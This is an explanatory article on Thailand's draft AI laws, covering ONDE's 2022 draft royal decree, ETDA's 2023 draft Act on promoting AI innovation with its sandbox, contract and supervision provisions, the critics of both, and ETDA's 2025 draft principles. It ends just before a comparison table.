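# Thailand's 2023 Draft Act on the Promotion and Support of AI Innovation

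## Two agencies and two draft laws, 2022 to 2023

The draft Act on the Promotion and Support of AI Innovation (the "2023 draft Act") was a proposed Thai law to help companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a public agency under Thailand's digital economy ministry, published it on 30 March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft Artificial Intelligence Promotion and Support Act*. The draft offered benefits to businesses that registered, a supervised setting for testing AI systems, and rules on data sharing, standards, contracts and risk assessment. It never became law, and Thailand was still consulting on an AI law in July 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026) describes a new ETDA draft of 9 July, open for comment until 14 August.

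The 2023 draft Act was the second of two draft AI laws. In 2022 the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE), which is under the same ministry, had drafted a Royal Decree on Business Operations that Use AI Systems (the "2022 draft decree"). It was the 2022 draft decree that contained the bans, compulsory registration and transparency duties a reader might expect in an AI law.

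### The ministry, its agencies and the national plan

The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society leads Thai policy on AI regulation. The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE) wrote the country's first AI ethics guideline, a non-binding document that the Cabinet approved on 2 February 2021. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) works on rules for online business. In November 2022, ETDA founded the AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) with two state research bodies, the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center and the National Science and Technology Development Agency. The clinic studies AI governance and publishes guidance for executives. This account of the two agencies comes from *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Thailand* (Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, 2025), which compares Thai and European law.

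Both agencies worked under a national AI action plan for 2022 to 2027, *แผนปฏิบัติการด้านปัญญาประดิษฐ์แห่งชาติเพื่อการพัฒนาประเทศไทย* (2022), by the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation and the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society. The Cabinet approved it on 26 July 2022. Thailand had come 60th in a 2020 ranking of governments' readiness for AI, which the two ministries blamed partly on the lack of a concrete national policy. They set out five strategies, on law and ethics, infrastructure, skills, research, and the use of AI in government and business. Their targets included 30,000 more people working in AI, 600 organisations using it, and one AI law or regulation in force ("at least one", according to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler). Either a royal decree or an Act would have met the last target.

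The plan gave officials grounds for either kind of law. Under its first strategy, the state would write rules to encourage appropriate use of AI and prevent misuse, and set up a body to enforce them. The fifth strategy, on business, included a sandbox (a supervised setting for trying out AI products) and a system of standards, both of which ETDA later wrote into the 2023 draft Act.

### Acts, royal decrees and notifications

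An Act is a statute that parliament passes and the king then signs. A royal decree ranks below an Act. A ministry prepares it and the king endorses it without a vote in parliament, but it can only use powers that an existing Act grants. A notification, which some sources translate as "announcement", ranks below a royal decree. An agency issues it to fill in the details and conditions of an Act. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler call making a royal decree "straightforward and prompt" and describe the parliamentary route as longer.

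ETDA's own royal decree on digital platforms took about two years from first hearing to legal force, even though a decree was the quick route. According to Legal60's *Thailand*, ETDA opened the first hearing on 15 July 2021, and the Cabinet approved the draft in principle on 25 October. The draft then went to the Council of State, the government's legal adviser. After the council's first round of work, ETDA scheduled another hearing for 10 to 25 March 2022. A further hearing followed on 21 September, when the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins expected the text to be final. The decree still needed the king's endorsement and publication in the Government Gazette, and would take effect 240 days after publication.

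ONDE could take this route because the Electronic Transactions Act of 2001 already gave the government power to issue such decrees. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang (2024) set out the reasoning in *Regulation on Artificial Intelligence Deployment*. Both teach law at Chulalongkorn University, and they adapted the article from work for ONDE. They sort regulation by whether it applies generally or to one industry, and by whether it acts before or after harm occurs. They argue that Thailand lacked a general framework for preventing harm from AI. A decree under the 2001 Act could supply one by setting minimum standards, as decrees had done in 2022 for digital platforms and digital identity services. Regulators of individual industries could then add their own rules.

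ETDA's project had a wider scope. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang list its five aims as a testing centre, data sharing, AI standards, risk assessment and standard contracts, and explain that ETDA's study therefore proposed an Act. A decree might not have been enough for the sandbox. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The global movement toward increased AI regulation*, ETDA could have waived certain laws and regulations for companies testing there. A decree is a weak basis for setting aside statutes, which rank above it. Oddly, this meant the government could have imposed duties on AI businesses without asking parliament but needed a parliamentary vote to help them.

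### What the 2022 draft decree contained

ONDE's draft defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, to meet objectives set by humans. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand’s Draft AI Regulation* (2023) adds that such systems could have different levels of autonomy and lists the techniques covered: machine learning, logic-based and knowledge-based methods, statistics, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. The general description follows a 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the list of techniques follows an annex to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The resulting definition was broad, and its reference to statistical methods, read literally, could cover a good deal of ordinary business software.

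The draft sorted AI systems into three tiers. The examples below come from Tilleke & Gibbins; *Thailand*, a briefing by Baker & McKenzie lawyers Buranatrevedhya and Saekow; and *การเดินหน้ากฎหมายปัญญาประดิษฐ์ของไทย*, a 2025 essay by ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์, researchers at the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI).

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Subliminal manipulation; social scoring; exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people; real-time remote biometric identification in public areas | Ban, with limited exceptions |
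| High-risk | AI in critical infrastructure, medical devices and autonomous vehicles; surveillance and facial recognition | Registration before launch, and measures to control risk |
| Limited-risk | Chatbots; impersonation; deepfakes | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |

Summaries of the prohibited tier differ on one item. Tilleke & Gibbins describe a ban on AI that accesses sensitive personal information such as age or disability, which would have outlawed many medical and insurance systems. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow describe a ban on AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The second reading is more plausible, because the European proposal contained a ban of that kind and ONDE's draft follows it closely elsewhere. Under Article 8, a service counted as high-risk if Annex C listed it as one that could lead to unfair discrimination or affect a person's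 rights and liberties.

A company offering a high-risk system (the provider) had to register it with the authority, which would then issue a mark of compliance. The provider also had to keep "appropriate measures" in place for as long as the service ran, and to correct the system if it fell short. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler list what these measures covered:

- risk management and data governance
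- technical documentation and automatic logs
- guidance for the organisations that put the system to use (deployers)
- human oversight and monitoring

Providers could write the measures themselves or adopt them from outside documents. Deployers had to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report risks of national importance to the authorities, and store the logs. They also shared the duty to maintain appropriate measures, as far as they could control them. Importers and distributors had to check that a system was registered and lawful, and act if it was not.

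A provider outside Thailand with users in the country had to appoint a local representative and follow the registration rules, even if its service was free. The authorities could respond to breaches by imposing fines, suspending a service or ordering compensation. Anyone who ran a business without the required registration faced criminal liability under the 2001 Act.

The decree would have exempted AI systems supervised by regulators such as the Bank of Thailand and the Securities and Exchange Commission, provided that those regulators' own rules on transparency and fairness were at least as strict. ETDA's platform decree contained a similar exemption for businesses under the same two regulators.

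### The debt to the EU's AI Act

When ONDE held its hearing in October 2022, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Thai drafters therefore worked from the EU's 2021 proposal. In May 2025, ETDA told an audience that the earlier Thai drafts followed the EU's framework, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand's draft AI law* also describes ONDE's draft as mirroring the structure of the European law.

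ONDE's draft followed the structure of the EU AI Act more closely than its detail. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler compare the draft with the final EU Act and find it lighter on almost every point. A European provider who concludes that a listed system is not high-risk must document that judgment and register the system, whereas a Thai provider would have had nothing to file. ONDE's draft required no quality management system and no declaration that a product met the rules. They count seven main duties for deployers in the EU Act and three in the Thai draft, which did not require deployers to assign a person to oversee the system or to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The draft also did not make a company that altered someone else's high-risk system responsible as its provider.

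Timing explains part of this gap. The European Parliament added the fundamental rights assessment during the negotiations, and the rule on documenting a "not high-risk" judgment also arrived after 2021, so ONDE's drafters could not have copied either. Quality management, the declaration of conformity and detailed duties for importers were already in the proposal. The drafters chose to leave these out, which would probably have lowered costs for business but created uncertainty, because the draft named the "appropriate measures" without giving any method for checking them.

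The sources disagree on whether high-risk systems would need a conformity assessment, a formal check against the legal requirements before launch. Tilleke & Gibbins wrote in May 2023 that they would. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, who work through the draft's obligations one by one, find no such duty. Theirs is the closer reading, but ONDE left many criteria and procedures to later sub-regulations, which could have added an assessment of this kind.

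### The drafting and the hearing of October 2022

The TDRI researchers ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ date ONDE's drafting to April 2022. ONDE gave the work to Chula Unisearch, Chulalongkorn University's research-services arm, and to scholars from the university's law faculty. The project included seven workshops and ended with a public hearing on 18 and 19 October 2022.

The same faculty was writing a voluntary code for companies at the time. โชคสุวัฒนสกุล, บุญอร่ามเรือง and colleagues (2022), in *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Guidelines 1.0*, explain that they joined ONDE's project partway through and tied their guidelines to it. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang were both in the group. The guidelines' glossary divides the market into providers, importers, distributors and users, as the European proposal did, and cites an article of that proposal beside one of the terms. The guidelines identify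 high-risk systems by giving each system a score, with credit scoring and public surveillance among the worked examples, whereas the decree relied on its annexed list. Because a score depends partly on who assigns it, a company can't simply look up whether its system is high-risk, as it could with the decree's list.

Netipatalachoochote and Pailler report that the Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur Association of Thailand feared the final decree would depart from the academic draft and reflect the ministry's preferences instead. The association had some reason to worry, because a royal decree, unlike a bill, does not have to pass through parliament, where opponents can fight a ministry's changes in public. The government never issued the decree.

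### A division of labour without a known plan

From the spring of 2023, Thailand had one draft law that would restrain AI businesses and another that would help them. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, later described them similarly in an article carried by Magzter. In 2023, Norton Rose Fulbright saw the two drafts as running in parallel and expected consistent enforcement of both to give Thailand secure and fair AI services.

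None of the published accounts shows that ETDA and ONDE planned this split. The best evidence comes from two pairs of writers close to the drafting, and neither pair mentions an agreement between the agencies. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang, from ONDE's side, describe ETDA's project as a separate study by Baker & McKenzie and Thammasat University's law faculty, with a different scope. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow, who work for Baker & McKenzie, describe two drafts from two regulators and call the plans for both uncertain.

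ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ write that Thailand first took up regulation because Europe had, then turned towards promotion when the Cabinet approved the action plan in July 2022. At its first meeting, the National AI Committee, which steers the plan, resolved that legislation must not obstruct the development of AI, and they connect the 2023 draft Act to this resolution. The dates fit their account only loosely. The ministries had a full text of the plan by January 2022, before ONDE began drafting, and ONDE went ahead with its hearing three months after the Cabinet approved the plan.

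The drafts also overlapped more than would be expected if the division had been planned. ETDA's draft had its own provisions on risk assessment and would have let regulators list AI systems for strict supervision, including some that foreign companies offered to Thai users. It is more likely that each team drafted what its client had asked for, and that the division of labour resulted from the clients' different requests.

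## What the 2023 draft Act would have done, and its two hearings

### The drafters and their summarisers

ETDA prepared the 2023 draft Act with the law firm Baker & McKenzie and Thammasat University's law faculty. According to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, their project produced the draft Act and two accompanying draft notifications, one on the AI sandbox and one on risk assessment. ETDA also worked with outside bodies on a report about AI governance in online business and a study of how to set up a centre for evaluating AI. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler find this preparatory work more business-oriented than the EU's. They add that the Thai government had assigned no body specifically to study how AI affects fundamental rights.

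Public knowledge of the draft's measures comes largely from summaries by lawyers and policy researchers. These give no section numbers and sometimes differ on whether a measure was a duty or an offer. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow, whose firm, Baker & McKenzie, helped write the draft, produced one widely used summary. They were well placed to know the text but had little reason to criticise it, and their summary contains no criticism. However, it is the only one of these summaries to mention the draft's two strongest powers, a list of AI systems under strict supervision and ETDA's corrective orders.

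*Navigating Thailand's AI Law*, the English version of the essay by TDRI researchers Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat, differs in places from the Thai version. It describes an AI Innovation Promotion Committee that would have set policy, defined standards and supported AI businesses. ETDA would have kept the register. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow also describe several powers for "regulators" but do not say which regulators. It is unclear who would have sat on the new committee, or how it would have worked with the National AI Committee, which already steered the action plan.

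The table separates the measures that a company could have ignored from those it would have had to obey.

| Measure | Whom it concerned | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and the AI Clinic | AI businesses | Voluntary |
| AI sandbox | AI businesses with a system to test | Voluntary |
| Data sharing | State agencies and companies | Apparently voluntary |
| AI standards | AI businesses | Unclear |
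| Minimum contract terms | AI providers and their customers | Apparently binding |
| Risk assessment | Some AI businesses | Guidance |
| Strict-supervision list | Operators of listed systems, including foreign ones | Binding |
| Corrective orders | AI service providers | Binding |
| Compensation fund | People harmed by AI | A benefit, with no known source of money |

### Registration, testing and data

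An AI business that registered with ETDA would have become eligible for certain benefits. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow name only one, the AI Clinic, which is almost certainly the AIGC. They mention no penalty for not registering, and they don't specify the entry conditions, any fee, or whether a foreign company could join.

The clinic was a modest inducement to register, because ETDA was already running it. ETDA's slides from September 2023 describe a consulting service staffed by the clinic's own team and a group of expert fellows. The clinic also had an AI readiness scan for organisations, a template for planning a use of AI, and a risk assessment. The Act might have given companies more reason to register by reserving some of these services for registered businesses, or by adding benefits that the summaries don't name.

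The AI sandbox offered more. A business testing its system there could have asked the regulator for recommendations. Several accounts call the sandbox an "AI Innovation Testing Centre", and Norton Rose Fulbright describes the centres as government-backed. ETDA had some experience with sandboxes. In 2023, it counted 15 participants testing in its sandbox for digital services and two participants in another for innovations.

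The main novelty would probably have been the power to waive laws and regulations for a test, which Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) treated as central to the draft. ETDA would have decided when a waiver was necessary. The accounts do not specify which laws it could have waived, whether another regulator would have had to agree before ETDA set aside that regulator's rules, or who would have paid if a test harmed someone. Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat write that companies in AI sandboxes would still follow existing laws on data privacy and other matters. That suggests a limit on the waiver, but they are discussing the promotional approach in general, and the draft may have set a different limit.

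The draft provided for data sharing between the state and the private sector, on terms meant to be secure and fair. Norton Rose Fulbright expected it to lead to guidelines and methods for exchanging or selling data, and thought a trade in training data might increase competition in the AI market. Small companies would probably have benefited, since they can rarely collect much data of their own. However, guidelines on how to share data do not oblige anyone to share it. None of the summaries mentions a duty on state agencies to open their records, or explains how the scheme would have dealt with personal data.

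The draft Act would also have protected confidential information that AI providers gave to government agencies. This protection mattered for the other benefits too, because companies applying for testing would probably have had to reveal how their systems worked.

### Standards, contracts and risk assessment

It is unclear whether the AI standards were compulsory. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler write that the Act would have been "mandating AI standards". In the English version of their essay, Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat go further, writing that the draft "mandates AI transparency, bias prevention, and user safety". The Thai version by ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ has no such sentence and mentions standards only as something the new committee would issue. The committee may have had to write standards that companies could choose whether to adopt. That would fit most of this evidence and suit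 a law meant to promote AI, but without the exact wording this is a guess.

The contract rules look firmer. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow refer to "required minimum contents" that a provider would have had to disclose to the public. The aims were transparency and the prevention of unfair, discriminatory clauses. The Thai version of the TDRI essay describes a framework of standard contracts that would protect consumers and set out the provider's responsibilities. Norton Rose Fulbright writes of templates for contractual risk, which would have lowered transaction costs for early-stage projects. A company could ignore a template but not a required minimum term. The draft may well have contained both. The minimum contents are unknown, as is what would have happened to a contract that lacked them. The accounts also leave unclear whether the rules would have covered contracts between businesses, which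 is how companies sell a good deal of AI.

Regulators could also have set criteria and methods for assessing the risks of an AI system, based on principles of AI ethics. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow call these "guidance for certain AI stakeholders" but don't identify the stakeholders. If the criteria and methods were only guidance, a company that assessed its risks differently, or not at all, would probably not have broken the law.

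### Powers over companies that had not volunteered

The draft Act would have let regulators list AI systems that companies could operate only under strict supervision. The list would have applied to companies whether or not they were on ETDA's register. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow add that it could have covered operators abroad that served users in Thailand, and that it would have imposed "some additional obligations". They do not describe the obligations or the grounds for listing a system.

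The list resembled the high-risk tier of the 2022 draft decree. However, ONDE had annexed a list of high-risk services to the decree, while ETDA's draft apparently let regulators choose the systems. A business reading the 2023 draft Act could not have worked out whether its product would be supervised. None of the summaries mentions a category of banned AI.

ETDA itself could have issued a corrective order to an AI service provider that did not meet "the necessary quality of service". The phrase could refer to the standards, to what the provider had promised its customers, or to a general test that ETDA would apply case by case. If it meant the standards, they would in effect have been binding, even though they looked voluntary elsewhere in the draft. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow do not say that the power was limited to registered providers, and they mention no penalty for disobeying an order.

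The compensation fund would have paid people harmed by an AI system when no one could find an accountable party, according to Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat. Such cases are plausible because several companies may contribute to one system. Digital Policy Alert also records a suggestion that Thailand might need new laws if AI ever became able to hold rights and responsibilities. Until then, a claimant would have had to find a person or company to hold liable.

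The accounts do not describe how the fund would have been financed. A levy on registered businesses would have discouraged registration, and a state grant would have made taxpayers cover losses that AI companies had caused. The accounts also do not explain how hard a claimant would have had to look for a responsible party before turning to the fund.

The 2023 draft Act was therefore less voluntary than its title suggests, though most of its binding powers were powers to make rules later. When the Act took effect, a company would have known little about its duties except that it had to meet some minimum contract terms and that ETDA could order it to correct a poor service. The TDRI researchers reasonably describe the draft as more flexible than either the EU's law or ONDE's, but that flexibility would have made it difficult for a company planning a product to predict what regulators would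 ask for a year later.

### The two companion notifications

Neither notification could have taken effect until parliament passed the Act. But ETDA drafted them early, which would have let businesses see some of the working detail alongside the Act.

According to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, the sandbox notification set out how a business would gain access to a testing centre. They give the other notification a short title, on the assessment of risks from the use of AI systems. The 2023 submission by BSA, a software industry association, gives a longer English title that begins "Guideline for Setting Criteria and Risk Assessment Methods". This wording supports the view that the assessment was guidance, and suggests that its intended readers included both the regulators who would set the criteria and the companies that would apply them.

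The accounts mention no companion text for the strict-supervision list, the contract terms, data sharing or the compensation fund. ETDA had apparently worked out testing and risk assessment in more detail than the measures that would have imposed the heaviest duties.

### An illustration: a start-up with a medical-imaging system

Suppose a start-up in Chiang Mai has built an AI system that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. The steps below follow the summaries of the draft.

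Under the 2023 draft Act, the start-up could have sold its system without registering, subject to the ordinary law on medical devices. If it had registered, it could have taken advice from the AIGC. That advice would have been more useful to it than to most companies, because healthcare was the AIGC's target sector in 2023. ETDA was running a course for healthcare executives and had an agreement with Mahidol University, two government health departments and the national electronics research centre.

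The start-up would have needed more X-rays to improve its system. The data-sharing guidelines might have given it and a state hospital a ready method for exchanging or selling the images. The hospital could presumably still have refused, and both would have had to protect patients' privacy.

The start-up could then have applied, under the sandbox notification, to test the system on a small number of cases with doctors checking every result. ETDA might have waived a rule that prevented the test. If that rule belonged to the medical-device regulator, it is uncertain whether ETDA could have waived it alone.

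After the tests, the start-up would have had to include the minimum terms in its contracts, if those terms applied to sales to hospitals. It could have used the risk-assessment guideline to check, for example, whether the system missed more tumours on images from older machines. If a regulator had put diagnostic imaging on the strict-supervision list, the start-up would have had additional obligations, and a foreign competitor selling to Thai hospitals might have had them too.

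If the system later began to miss tumours, ETDA could have ordered the start-up to correct it. A patient whose cancer was missed would have claimed first against the hospital or the start-up. The compensation fund would have paid only if the patient could find no one accountable, which seems unlikely with one supplier and one hospital.

The 2022 draft decree would have given the start-up much less choice. It treated AI in medical devices as high-risk, so the company would have had to register before launch and keep risk controls in place for as long as it offered the service.

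### The hearings of April and August 2023

ETDA took comments on the first version for two weeks, from 30 March to 13 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Netipatalachoochote and Pailler give a different date for the first hearing, 11 April 2022, but the year is almost certainly wrong. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow write that ETDA first introduced the draft in early 2023, and Norton Rose Fulbright wrote in July 2023 that the hearing took place "early this year". The TDRI researchers also place the drafting after the Cabinet approved the action plan in July 2022. 11 April 2023 fell within the consultation period, so Netipatalachoochote and Pailler may be referring to a meeting that ETDA held two days before comments closed.

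ETDA then revised the draft and held a second hearing on 10 August 2023. BSA's written comments, dated 18 August, covered both the draft Act and the notification on risk assessment. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler write as if both hearings dealt with all three texts. But Digital Policy Alert's entry on the first hearing mentions only the Act, so ETDA may have added the notifications for the second.

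No published comparison shows what ETDA changed between the two versions, but the dates of the summaries offer a weak clue. Digital Policy Alert's entry on the first consultation and Norton Rose Fulbright's article of July 2023 cover the sandbox, data sharing, standards, contracts and risk assessment. The strict-supervision list, the corrective orders and the compensation fund appear only in accounts written after ETDA revised the draft. ETDA could have added them in response to comments that the first version protected the public too little. But the early accounts are very short and may have left these measures out.

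Little of what respondents said is on record, and BSA's submission is the clearest case. The association represents companies that sell software to businesses, and its members in 2026 included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. In its 2023 submission, it welcomed the Thai government's leadership in drafting laws to promote AI. Commenting on the 2026 draft AI Act, BSA (2026) writes that its "previous submissions" asked for definitions in line with those used abroad, to reduce conflicts between legal systems and make compliance easier, and argued that the risks of AI depend on the particular use. BSA had commented in both 2023 and 2025 and does not distinguish between those submissions, so some of these points may date only from 2025.

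The argument about particular uses would have applied with some force to the strict-supervision list. If a regulator had listed all medical-imaging AI, for instance, the list would have covered software that sorts scans into folders as well as software that diagnoses cancer. BSA's members also had a direct interest, because they were foreign companies whose services the list could have covered.

The draft did not advance after the second hearing. In a November 2023 notice to clients, Baker McKenzie (2023) still presented ETDA's and ONDE's texts as drafts and advised developers, importers, distributors and deployers to be cautious about building AI into their businesses. ETDA's plans for 2024, set out in the September slides, did not mention the draft Act. They placed AI governance under the heading "Self-regulate" and included spreading the AIGC's guidelines and tools more widely and running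 a second executive course, this time for finance.

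## Objections, a two-year pause and the single set of principles of 2025

### Too little protection or too much regulation

Critics of the two drafts disagreed about what was wrong with them. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler argue that Thailand did too little for fundamental rights, starting with the research behind the laws. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights drew on interviews with 91 experts to study AI in social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. Its findings contributed to the rights assessment that the EU AI Act requires of some deployers. In Thailand, Netipatalachoochote and Pailler find mainly work for business, such as ETDA's sandbox notification and its governance guideline for executives. They do not object to a law that supports companies, and they think research on rights would help companies too, because customers and investors would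 trust Thai AI more.

Their article shows that ETDA was working mainly for business, which was the Act's stated purpose, but it does not show that the Act would have weakened anyone's rights. The business-oriented documents they list came from ETDA and its partners, and the list leaves out ONDE's seven workshops. But their detailed complaints all concern ONDE's 2022 draft decree and the duties in the EU AI Act that it lacked. They say little about the 2023 draft Act beyond describing its contents.

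The Bangkok Post editorial *AI has potential, but care needed* dealt more directly with the promotional approach. It apparently dates from early 2025, when Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra had just announced an AI law meant mainly to strengthen business and the economy. The newspaper did not name the 2023 draft Act, but it discussed an AI promotion committee and a public hearing held two years earlier. It objected that the prime minister had not mentioned consumers, and it asked whether the law would override personal data protection. It also asked whether the committee should consist only of government agencies, such as the Bank of Thailand, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the civil aviation authority, with no healthcare professionals.

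Other critics faulted both drafts for "broad frameworks and burdensome rules", according to Global Law Experts' *AI*, an article on a lawyers' directory. The article does not name the critics. "Burdensome" fits the 2022 draft decree, which made registration compulsory, much better than the 2023 draft Act, most of which a company could have ignored. "Broad" fits both, since the decree covered a very wide range of software and the Act would have let regulators choose which systems to supervise.

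Some critics found the decree too heavy, while Netipatalachoochote and Pailler found it too light. Both complaints are reasonable, because the decree's vague "appropriate measures" left companies unsure how much to spend on compliance and users unsure how much protection to expect.

### The case for promotion first

Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat, the TDRI researchers, argue that strict rules could make Thailand more dependent on foreign AI. If Thailand copied the EU's requirements, local developers might struggle to meet them, while foreign companies whose products already complied could keep selling. They add that digital regulations were already expanding and overlapping. But they don't think promotion alone is enough, because voluntary schemes might not keep up with new risks of bias or misuse of personal data. They suggest a third approach, in which the law would limit AI that could endanger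 life and safety, while non-binding ethical principles would guide the rest.

Lawyers at Baker & McKenzie argued more firmly for promotion in The Thaiger's *Thailand gears up for stricter AI regulations, eyeing legal framework*, a 2024 news report. Pattaraphan Paiboon thought comprehensive regulation might be premature because Thai businesses were at an early stage of using AI. Her colleague Dhiraphol Suwanprateep wanted the government to concentrate on support, as China had done with rules to promote the AI industry in Shenzhen. If Thailand had to regulate something, he suggested starting with generative AI. Their firm had helped ETDA write the 2023 draft Act, which took the same approach of promoting AI.

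Some evidence supports Pattaraphan's premise. According to UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), prepared with Thai institutions including TDRI, 18 percent of firms were using AI. But another 74 percent were preparing to do so. If those plans were serious, regulation would not have been premature for long.

### What the agencies did during the pause

Neither draft became law in 2024, but both agencies kept working on AI rules. The Thaiger reported that ONDE's secretary-general, Putchapong Nodthaisong, said a subcommittee would discuss drafting AI regulations by the end of May, with the aim of penalising breaches of AI ethics. It also reported that ETDA's executive director, Chaichana Mitrpant, described a joint study with Thammasat University on regulation in Europe and Brazil. ONDE was apparently still interested in penalties while ETDA was emphasising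 sandboxes and incentives.

ETDA was also still developing its promotional law. The version described in 2024 would have required ETDA to help government agencies and companies share information. It would also have set up a system for certifying AI standards, with a logo to help consumers choose products. The logo makes it more likely that the standards in ETDA's draft were voluntary, since a logo helps consumers most when only some products carry it.

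Meanwhile ETDA published a guideline on generative AI for organisations, which did not require an Act. UNESCO lists it alongside the earlier one for executives. ETDA also surveyed how ready organisations were to use AI. Its *AI Readiness Measurement* (2024), a set of slides dated 3 October, defines readiness by five things: strategy and organisational capability, infrastructure and data, staff, technology, and governance.

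Guidance could not fill gaps in the law. UNESCO found that the Personal Data Protection Act gave people no explicit right to object to automated decisions. Public bodies did not have to assess how the AI they bought would affect human rights. Copyright law left it unclear whether a developer could train a model on protected works. Judging by summaries of the 2023 draft Act, it would not have settled any of these points.

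At a session on 2 May 2025, ETDA explained why it had decided to start again. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, it said that the earlier drafts followed the EU's framework and needed revising to suit local conditions because Thai law and technology had changed. This is a good reason for replacing the 2022 draft decree, which ONDE had modelled on an EU proposal that was out of date by 2024. It is a weaker reason for replacing the 2023 draft Act, which had no known list of banned AI and drew much less on the EU's framework. It also does not explain why the revision took two years. ETDA may have wanted to see the final EU Act first, though this reason does not appear in the published accounts.

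### The 2025 draft principles

In May 2025 ETDA published an outline of a single AI law (the "2025 draft principles") with two main risk categories. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, prohibited-risk AI meant systems whose harm could not be mitigated, and using them might become a crime. High-risk AI could affect fundamental rights or public safety but would remain lawful, subject to extra duties.

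Sectoral regulators, rather than the law itself, would have listed the systems in each category for their own industries, on the theory that a banking or transport authority understands the risks there best. A central enforcement agency would have coordinated these regulators and covered industries without one. As with the strict-supervision list of 2023, a company could not have determined from the law alone whether its product was high-risk.

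A provider of high-risk AI would have had to manage risk using a recognised framework, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or that of the US standards agency NIST. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, a provider who did not follow such a framework would not automatically have broken the law, but could have been liable for a wrongful act if the failure led to harm. If the Chiang Mai start-up had skipped the framework's checks on its X-ray system and the system had then missed a tumour, the patient could have cited the skipped checks as evidence of carelessness.

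Providers would also have had to report serious incidents to the enforcement agency. Deployers would have had to ensure human oversight, keep logs, check the quality of their input data, tell people whose rights or interests the system might affect, and cooperate with investigations. The human oversight duty addressed one of Netipatalachoochote and Pailler's complaints about the 2022 draft decree. Global Law Experts also list a duty to assess potential impacts, which would have addressed another, but Tilleke & Gibbins' fuller account does not include it.

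Foreign providers would have needed a legal representative in Thailand. Press reports, including The Phuket News' *New AI law wins government support* (2025), apply this requirement to overseas AI companies in general. Tilleke & Gibbins limits it to providers of high-risk AI, which is more plausible because the firm lists it among the high-risk duties. Companies that used AI to generate content would have had to label that content or tell consumers in some other way.

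#### Rights and responsibility

People affected by an AI decision would have had the right to be told that AI was involved, to receive an explanation and to contest the result. Norton Rose Fulbright describes these rights as applying to anyone subject to such a decision, but Tilleke & Gibbins writes that they were still under consideration and might cover only high-risk AI. Even rights limited to high-risk AI would have helped fill the gap UNESCO found in data protection law.

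Other principles concerned the legal effect of what AI systems do. No one could have denied legal force to a contract or an official decision merely because AI had produced it. A human would always have been responsible, and developers and users could not have escaped responsibility just by arguing that the system was unpredictable. There was an exception for unforeseeable errors. For example, a hotel whose AI sales agent offered a 2,000-baht room for 20 baht would not have been bound by the offer if it could not reasonably have foreseen the error and the customer knew, or could have known, that the price was a mistake.

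#### Data and testing

The text-and-data-mining exception would have let developers copy and analyse online material to train AI without asking each copyright holder. As in the EU, rights holders could have reserved their works from commercial use. BSA urged ETDA to include such an exception. Copyright Alliance's *Thailand Draft AI Principles* (2025) opposed it, pointing out that a market for licences already existed. An opt-out system makes owners responsible for protecting their works, which is a real burden for individual authors. Under licensing, developers have to pay, which would probably be hardest for small Thai companies.

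In the AI sandbox, a company would have tested its system under an agreement with the agency in charge. It could have reused personal data collected for another purpose if the project served the public interest. A company acting in good faith would not have faced penalties for harm caused during the test, but it would still have had to pay damages to anyone it injured. It is unclear from summaries of the 2023 draft Act who would have paid for such harm under that draft.

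#### The AIGC and enforcement

ETDA proposed no new regulator. The AIGC, by then called the AI Governance Center, would have overseen the law while continuing to advise organisations, support sandboxes and collect data on AI readiness. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* also mentions two planned committees, one to issue policies and frameworks and the other to monitor risks. Giving the AIGC both oversight and advisory roles would have saved money and used its experience, but a company might hesitate to ask for frank advice from a centre that also coordinated enforcement.

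The enforcement agency and sectoral regulators could have jointly ordered a company to stop providing or using prohibited or high-risk AI. If it refused, they could have told an online platform to remove the service. If that failed, or the service was not on a platform, they could have asked the digital economy ministry to have internet providers block it. Officials could also have entered premises to seize products containing prohibited AI. The penalties had not been settled, but Global Law Experts mention fines and the loss of innovation support, as well as possible criminal penalties for deepfakes and election misinformation.

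### What "merging" the drafts meant

Norton Rose Fulbright describes the 2025 consultation as an effort to merge the two earlier drafts, and The Thaiger also reports that they "will be merged". ETDA had written a new outline covering the subjects of both drafts, rather than combining their articles, and planned to turn it into one law. This would be primary legislation, whereas ONDE's duties for business would have come in by royal decree. The table compares the three texts, based on summaries of each.

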